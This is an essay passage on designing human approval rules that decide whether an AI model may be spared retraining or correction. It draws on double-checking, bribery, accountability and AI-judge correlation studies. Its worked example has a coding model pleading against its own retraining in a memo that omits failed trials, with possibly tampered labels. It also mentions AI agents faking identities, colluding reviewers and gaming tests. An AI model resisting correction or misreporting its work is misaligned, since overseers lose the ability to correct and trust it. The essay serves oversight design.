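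The example assumes that approvers care only about the outcome and their own time, which is unfair to the many people who would read the log because it is their job. It also assumes that a single check always works. If checks were unreliable, a second one would be worth more. Still, the example shows why Sagan's worry about guards who rely on one another applies even to people who each have a veto.

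Unanimity also distributes blame unevenly. If the approvers wrongly spare the model, all three share the blame, but if the specialist refuses and the release slips by a month, everyone knows who caused the delay. An approver who cares about her reputation may therefore feel more responsible for refusing than for signing, when a safeguard should have the opposite effect.

### Two nurses and one medicine

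The best field evidence comes from hospitals, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before one gives it to a patient. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues sent observers to nine wards of an Australian children's hospital, where they watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared it with the patient's medical record.

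Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses skipped the check or left it incomplete for only 6.5% of these. But in 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse had shared information that could influence the other. Only 36 checks, or 1.0%, were independent. A nurse who asks a colleague to confirm that a syringe holds five millilitres has already supplied the answer. The coding model's engineer does the same if she asks the specialist to confirm that two labels were wrong.

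Where policy required a double-check, doses that got one were not significantly less likely to contain an error than doses that didn't. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit. It also can't show whether independent checks work, because it included so few of them. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

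Double-checks that nurses chose to make seemed to work better. Policy let nurses decide whether to request a second check for 1,577 doses, and they requested one for about a quarter. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the double-checked doses, and any errors were likely to be less serious. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they asked for. But nurses who ask for checks may also be more careful, and they may choose moments when a colleague has time to look properly. The study did not assign checks at random, so it can't separate these explanations.

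Other research is no more encouraging about required checks, though much of it is weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and Li, 2020) reviewed 13 studies. Only three were of high quality, and only one of those showed fewer errors with double-checking. Most of the studies that compared double with single checks did not establish whether the double-checks were independent, and Koyama and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to say that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Some researchers worked on both this review and the hospital study. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, agreeing that good studies are scarce but defending the judicious use of independent checks.

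Survey comparisons between hospitals are hard to learn from. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, Italian units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked everything. But units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. Checking some drugs probably isn't worse than checking none. The units with partial checks might have introduced them because they had already noticed many errors, or they might report errors more honestly.

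Simulations show more directly what goes wrong during a check. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 errors in ordering or preparing medicines that a double-check could have caught, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, nurses checked the step that was wrong but did not notice the mistake. In the others, the problem lay elsewhere in the checking, so telling nurses to try harder would not have fully solved it. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants carried out a median of one of the seven steps of a double-check.

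*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of research on why nurses skip or shorten checks, lists many ordinary causes, including interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and the belief that the risk is low. It also notes that a record of a completed check does not mean that both nurses checked independently. All these problems could affect people who approve decisions about an AI, but they would probably see a few cases a month instead of several an hour, and they could take days over each one. However, some of their checks would be much harder than comparing a label with a prescription.

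### Bribery experiments

Businesses and governments often require two people to approve a payment or a contract, partly to prevent bribery. Germans call this the four-eyes principle. The idea is that a briber would have to corrupt two officials, each of whom would fear that the other was honest.

Economists test the four-eyes principle with games played for real money. One player can offer a bribe to an official, who risks being caught by accepting it and can then do the briber a favour at other people's expense. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) found that two officials deciding together behaved more corruptly than officials deciding alone. This may be because arguments about profit dominated the pairs' messages and crowded out concern for the people the bribe would hurt.

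Experiments have produced conflicting results. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, reports that two earlier experiments, including Schikora's, found more corruption with a second official, while another found less. Talking may help officials justify the bribe to each other, which could explain the increase. Horten tested this by letting only some pairs of officials communicate, and found no significant effect. But this was a student's seminar paper, so it is weak evidence that communication makes no difference. The experiments don't establish whether a second official reduces bribery.

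In these games both officials gain from accepting the bribe, so the second is as tempted as the first, much like two approvers who share a release bonus. The games provide little evidence of how an approver with no stake in the release would behave.

### Making people answer for their decisions

If people act less carefully when they share responsibility, the obvious remedy is to make each of them personally accountable. This has worked for simple tasks. In a later experiment by Williams, Harkins and Latané, people who were told that the equipment could measure each person's shouting separately no longer made less effort in groups. But careful review is harder to measure than shouting. A company can record whether the specialist opened the log and for how long, but not how hard she thought about it.

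Evidence from aviation is more mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots flying simulated routes with automated aids that sometimes failed or gave wrong information. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and it doesn't prove that feeling accountable made pilots check. Conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. If so, a company might gain more by choosing conscientious approvers than by stating on the form that each approver is personally responsible.

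The kind of accountability also matters. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that having to justify a decision improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, and they must not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience must be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached the decision, not only how it turned out.

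When people know their audience's views, they tend to move towards them. An approver who has to explain herself to a vice president with a release date to meet is fully accountable, but for meeting that date rather than for judging well whether to spare the model. And people who learn only after deciding that they must justify themselves tend to defend what they have already done. A company that questioned approvers only after a spared model caused trouble might therefore improve their excuses without improving how they decide.

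Even the right kind of accountability does not correct every bias. Lerner and Tetlock also describe experiments in which accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details because they were trying hard to use everything they were given. This could be a serious problem when an AI writes a long memo, because a diligent approver might spend her effort on dozens of true but unimportant claims.

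When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots to describe how they had made their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" instrument readings that they had expected to see but that had never appeared. An approver who expected the labels to be wrong might likewise sincerely say that she had compared them with the saved list when she had not. Her signature would then record only what she believes she checked, and a colleague could verify it only if the comparison itself had been saved at the time.

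## How could an approval rule for sparing an AI be written?

A company could write a one-page rule under which a correction goes ahead on schedule unless several named people, none of whom works on the model, have each recorded a reason that somebody else can check. Any reprieve would end on a fixed date. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a rule as a whole. The support for its parts comes from calculations, experiments on other tasks and practice in other fields, and some parts have much more support than others.

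### What happens if nobody decides

The default decides what happens when approvers are busy, absent or divided. If the coding model's retraining needs a new signature to begin, anyone who wants to spare the model only has to keep the approvers arguing. Delay doesn't spare the model if the retraining starts automatically on Monday morning unless the approval system stops it. Filing a request must not postpone the retraining either, because one person could then spare the model for a while without anyone else's approval.

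A sound model may be retrained because its approvers are ill or too busy to read the file. A company can make this less likely by naming deputies in advance. It can also save a copy of the model before retraining and restore it if the panel later finds that the test was faulty. Restoring that copy would also spare the model from correction, so it should need the same approvals.

Setting a default in the rule has good support, because something has to happen when people fail to agree. In Chiang and colleagues' first experiment, which set no default, some groups let the algorithm settle their disagreements.

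### One person to order a correction, several to cancel it

The rule can let any one of several people order a correction but require a panel to cancel it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives an argument for this asymmetry, using a hypothetical example in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead. The unilateralist's curse is that when any one person can act, the action happens too often, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

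This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, each person has about a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking a harmful act worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. If any one of five managers could cancel the coding model's retraining, the same error rate would mean they wrongly spared it about 58% of the time.

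The curse also applies in reverse when any one person can block an act. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. Under a unanimity rule, any approver can block a decision to spare the AI, which is why unanimity blocked so many sound cases in the earlier calculations. Letting any one person order a correction leads to still more corrections, so under an asymmetric rule too many models will be corrected.

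Letting any one person order a correction leads to more unnecessary corrections, which is acceptable when corrections do little harm and can be reversed, and missed faults are serious. For example, ten people might each have the power to pause a model, with a 5% chance of being alarmed by a sound model and a 30% chance of being alarmed by a faulty one, independently of the others. If one person's order is enough, the company pauses 40% of sound models and 97% of faulty ones. If two people have to agree, it pauses 9% of sound models and 85% of faulty ones. If sound and faulty models are equally common, one-person authority is better when missing a fault is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as an unnecessary pause. Missing a fault would usually be that much worse than a one-day pause before release. It might not be that much worse than unnecessarily withdrawing a model that thousands of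 customers rely on, so the company could let one person order a pause and require two for a permanent withdrawal.

Reversible acts can still lead to what Bostrom and colleagues call a "tug-o-war", in which each side undoes what the other has done. A manager who distrusts the coding model might order a new pause every time the panel lifts the last one. The rule should therefore require new evidence for a second pause, as it should for a second appeal.

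Bostrom and colleagues recommend counteracting the curse, for instance by taking a majority vote or demanding stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, the act is as likely to be good as bad, and people's errors are typically as large as the value at stake. A person who would otherwise act on any estimate above zero should then wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 times the typical error if one other person could act, and 1.0 times if three others could. By the same reasoning, someone with a veto should block a proposal only when it looks clearly bad. This resembles the reasoning that leads jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory to vote to convict despite their doubts. A company that has deliberately chosen excess correction should therefore ask its approvers to vote on what they found, without adjusting for their power to block.

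Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their advice, since dissidents who defied their peers often turned out to be right. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, uses this admission to argue against them. The asymmetric rule partly answers the objection, because a lone dissenter can still stop a model, though she can't spare one on her own. That limit matters if only she sees that the test was wrong, but she can still take her evidence to the panel.

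### How many must agree

The number of approvals required should depend on the stakes. Requiring two of three approvers is sensible for minor faults, where wrongly sparing the AI and wrongly correcting it do comparable harm. Requiring all three is better for severe faults, because a persuader then has to convince every approver rather than only the two easiest to convince. Beyond two or three approvers, a company usually gains more from better evidence than from adding people.

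The rule should also set the number of approvals in advance. If it required agreement from "all available approvers", someone could reduce the number needed by calling the meeting while the security specialist was on holiday.

### Who may serve

Good approvers need several qualities that one person rarely has. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, adopt four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Overseers must understand the system, have the power to intervene, control their own actions, and want to do the job properly. The coding model's engineer understands it well, but her wish to ship it may conflict with overseeing it properly. An outsider without that conflict may not know where the logs are.

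The engineer could therefore act as a witness. She would explain the system and answer questions, while the votes went to a tester from another product group, a compliance officer whose pay doesn't depend on the release, and someone from outside the company. The voters should report to different people. The main drawback is that they would understand the model less well than she does and need longer to decide. The company would also have to show an outsider confidential material.

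The case for choosing approvers this way is reasonable but indirect. Google's managers, who had not spent long hours talking to LaMDA, were not persuaded by the evidence that had convinced Lemoine, and a release bonus can lead a whole panel to accept weaker proof. No experiment has compared panels of insiders and outsiders on a decision like this. Ditz and colleagues recommend clear conflict-of-interest policies, mandatory disclosure and training in how to recognise manipulation. These measures are cheap, but disclosure does not remove a conflict of interest, so an approver who declares one should step aside.

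An outside approver also needs real authority. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. This would happen to an outside approver who could only comment on a summary written by the company. The researchers also include retraining a system, after watching it over many tasks, in longer-term oversight, and suggest that a compliance officer could require this retraining. That fits a rule under which such an officer can order a correction without anyone else's approval.

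### Can an AI reviewer be an approver?

An AI reviewer could read the coding model's whole log in minutes, and it has no bonus to lose. The main reason not to give it a vote is that language models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied how models answer thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

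Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The preference remained after they adjusted for accuracy, but they could not prove that similarity caused it. An AI reviewer that resembles the coding model might accept that model's memo too easily.

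Studies from 2026 measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were logically related. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops.

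| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Shop labels (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three leading models in the last row were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In Kohli's study, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the models' errors were independent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the apparent errors may be fair disagreements about ambiguous sentences. But the models' errors were still strongly correlated on sentences that people found easy. Asking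 the models to reason step by step made the correlation slightly worse. Kohli estimated that panels of people would provide about twice as much independent information, assuming that the people were interchangeable.

Choosing a reviewer from another developer may help only a little. In Kohli's main test, errors were almost as correlated between models from different developers (0.39) as between models from the same developer (0.44), and Hossain and colleagues found no advantage in using different developers among leading models. *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.34 between model families and 0.53 within them. In Hossain and colleagues' test, combining six leading models with five smaller ones raised the independent information from 1.9 judges' worth to 3.8. But this mixed panel was right slightly less often than the three leading models in the table, because the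 smaller models were much less accurate.

AI panels can still be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel was more accurate than any of its members, though Kohli's was only about as accurate as its best member, or less accurate. None of these studies tested whether AI reviewers make the same mistakes as human approvers, or how they judge a model's defence of itself. Until someone tests this, the rule could have an AI reviewer list discrepancies in the log and require a human approver to answer each one in writing. The AI reviewer's agreement would not count towards the threshold. If it was wrong, or colluded with the coding model, it could still waste the approvers' time or falsely reassure them, but it could not replace a missing human approval.

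### Proving who approved

An approval is worthless if someone else gave it in the approver's name. Ditz and colleagues assume that attackers, including AI agents, will try to steal overseers' login details. An agent that obtained an approver's login details could approve sparing itself from correction, however careful the real approver was. According to the British government's AI Security Institute, an AI agent under test in 2026 used false online identities to press for an approval, which a human refused.

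The company should therefore accept approvals only through a system that the model cannot reach, from people whose identities it has checked in person. An email or chat message shouldn't count, even if it sounds like the specialist. The Bybit theft showed that genuine signers can approve the wrong thing if their screens show false information, so each approver also needs an independent display of exactly which correction she is cancelling. These checks take some effort, and a lost security key could mean that a sound model is corrected when it would otherwise have been spared. But the principle behind them is well established in computer security, and they are needed whether or not the model is persuasive.

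### Evidence and reasons

Along with the model's memo, approvers should get the original records directly from the machines that made them. Before hearing from the others, each approver should write down what she checked and found. They should then exchange reasons, discuss them and vote. The experiments on discussion support the individual steps better than this exact order. The process would take perhaps a day or two of each approver's time.

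The written judgment should name the reason for sparing the model, the record that supports it and a finding that would prove it wrong. "The labels were wrong during the trials" would qualify as a reason, but "retraining would damage valuable skills" would qualify only after somebody had retrained a copy and measured the damage. Commercial value and the model's own objections would not count as reasons by themselves. Some true claims will fail this requirement because nobody can test them in time, so some sound models will be corrected unnecessarily.

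The rule should also specify whether approvers have to agree on the same reason. Otherwise, the specialist might sign because of the labels, the compliance officer because the permission notice was ambiguous, and the outsider because of the damaged skills. The approval would then be unanimous even though each argument had convinced only one person.

Suppose three approvers read a memo that makes three false claims, and each claim has an independent 10% chance of convincing each approver. The chance that every approver finds at least one claim convincing is 2.0%, but requiring them all to be convinced by the same claim lowers the chance of sparing the model to 0.3%. The requirement also makes sparing the model less likely when the claims are true. If each of three true claims had a 40% chance of convincing each approver, the chance would fall from 48% to 18%. Discussion among the approvers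 should recover some of that loss.

### Limits on appeals

An AI that can keep submitting new arguments will eventually find one that works. The rule could allow only one appeal, brought by a person and based on evidence that the first panel did not have. The appeal panel should know about the refusal. The limit has to apply to each correction, not to each request, or an employee could withdraw a failing request and submit a new one the next day.

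The company could also keep the approvers' reasons from the model until the correction is over, so that it can't use them to write a better memo. An honest model then couldn't clear up a misunderstanding, although the engineer still could. The calculations on repeated attempts clearly support some limit on appeals, but they don't show whether one appeal is better than two.

### An expiry date for the reprieve, and a review date for the rule

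The rule can give each reprieve an expiry date so that a mistaken one does not become permanent by default. Retraining then starts automatically on that date unless the panel renews the reprieve.

Renewal should depend on new evidence, not just another vote. If three approvers unanimously spare a sound model 51% of the time, as in the earlier calculations, a sound model would get through three renewals by fresh panels only 13% of the time. A faulty model with a strong argument, which persuades all three approvers 73% of the time, would get through 39% of the time. Repeated votes on the same memo would therefore favour faulty models with strong arguments over sound ones. A better rule would set the expiry date by how long it takes to test the reason for the reprieve, and renew the reprieve only if the model passes. This requires an extra test for every spared model. The case for this rule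 is based mostly on logic, since no study appears to have measured how expiry dates affect such decisions.

The approval rule also needs a review date, as aviation's experience with a two-person rule shows. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 used the door to lock out his captain and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Within days, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant usually came in when one pilot went to the toilet.

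In 2016 the agency relaxed this advice and let airlines decide after assessing their own risks. Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. They argued that it had not made flying safer and had created new risks, partly because the cockpit door had to stay open longer and more people had access to the cockpit. Crashes like the Germanwings one are so rare that nobody could measure whether the rule prevented any, so the airlines' decision doesn't prove that it was useless. But they were right to also consider the dangers it added.

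An approval rule for AI also adds dangers. More people see confidential logs, there are more credentials to steal, and managers may take greater risks because they trust the panel to catch mistakes. After a year, the company could count how many requests the panel refused, how many of the AIs it spared later failed a test, and how many planted false memos it approved. If the rule had little effect, the company could change it before an accident or a missed release forced it to.

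### The coding model goes through the procedure

On Monday the coding model fails its folder test. The test lead, who can order retraining alone, orders it for the following Monday. The company holds the release, saves a copy of the model and schedules the retraining to start automatically.

On Tuesday the engineer accepts the model's claims about the labels, the permission notice and its skills, and files a request to spare it. She can answer the approvers' questions but has no vote. An AI reviewer reads the full log and reports that the memo leaves out two failed trials in folders whose labels nobody disputes. The approvers have to answer that point in writing.

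The three approvers work separately on Wednesday and Thursday. The tester from another group compares the log with a saved list of correct labels and finds that two labels in the log are wrong, as the model said. The compliance officer reads the permission notice and agrees that it is ambiguous. The outsider, who has access to the machine that ran the trials, discovers that somebody changed the two labels on Tuesday morning, after the trials. None of them finds any measurement of damaged skills.

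If the approvers had voted on Thursday under a rule that required only two of three signatures and accepted any reason, the model probably would not have been retrained. On Friday the outsider shows the others the record of the change, and the tester withdraws his support for the claim about the labels. The compliance officer still thinks the notice was ambiguous, but she can't explain the two trials that the memo left out. No reason has three supporters, so the retraining starts on Monday without a new order.

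The final record lists who ordered the correction and who asked to cancel it. It also includes the memo, the AI reviewer's objection, each approver's notes from before the meeting, the votes and the record of the changed labels. After retraining, the company adds a comparison of the new model's skills with those of the saved copy, to help the next panel judge a similar warning. The company should investigate separately who changed the labels, and this is urgent if the model did it. It should also start saving its logs as soon as a test fails. If it had done so on Monday, the tester could have settled the question on his own.

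If the labels really were wrong during the trials and every failure involved one of them, all three approvers could sign for that reason and spare the model from retraining for two weeks. The model would stay unreleased while the company corrected the labels and reran the test. If the model passed, the panel could cancel the retraining. If it failed, the retraining would start when the two weeks ended.

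In both versions the panel uses about seven days of people's time and finishes before the retraining was due to begin. The weak point is the record of when the labels changed, because if that were also false, all three approvers could sign in good faith for the same false reason. The company could still catch the fault in the rerun, unless the model recognised the test and behaved well because of it.

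### Objections

Extra signatures add little protection against an argument that almost everyone finds convincing, so the rule also requires approvers to have a record that the model didn't write. A persuasive model would then have to tamper with the evidence as well, which is harder and leaves more traces. The model might also persuade the company's leaders to suspend the rule. Any change to the rule should therefore need the same approvals as a reprieve, and should not apply to cases already under way. These measures would not stop an AI that controlled the records and the approval system as well as the conversation.

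A divided panel doesn't cause deadlock, because the correction goes ahead. It is harder to write a rule for corrections that are themselves dangerous, such as shutting down a model that helps to dispatch ambulances. The company should have a replacement ready, either an older model or human staff, before it puts a model in such a role. If it has none, the rule could let two approvers postpone the shutdown once, for a day. This exception should be narrow, because it would give a model that wanted to avoid correction a reason to make itself hard to replace or to exaggerate the emergency.

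The rule will sometimes damage a useful system. A saved copy makes most of that damage reversible, though customers will still have waited and the company will have paid for the training. Whether AI systems could have interests is an open question. If they do, a wrongful correction might also wrong the model, and keeping a copy that nobody ever runs might not make up for it. The model's plea is weak evidence on that question, because a system trained on human writing could produce a moving plea whether or not it had anything to lose. The company could ask someone with no vote and no stake in a release to present the case for the model's interests to the approvers. The rule could also treat deletion differently from other corrections and require several people to agree before anyone deletes the last copy of a model, since deleting it adds little safety if the company can store it securely.
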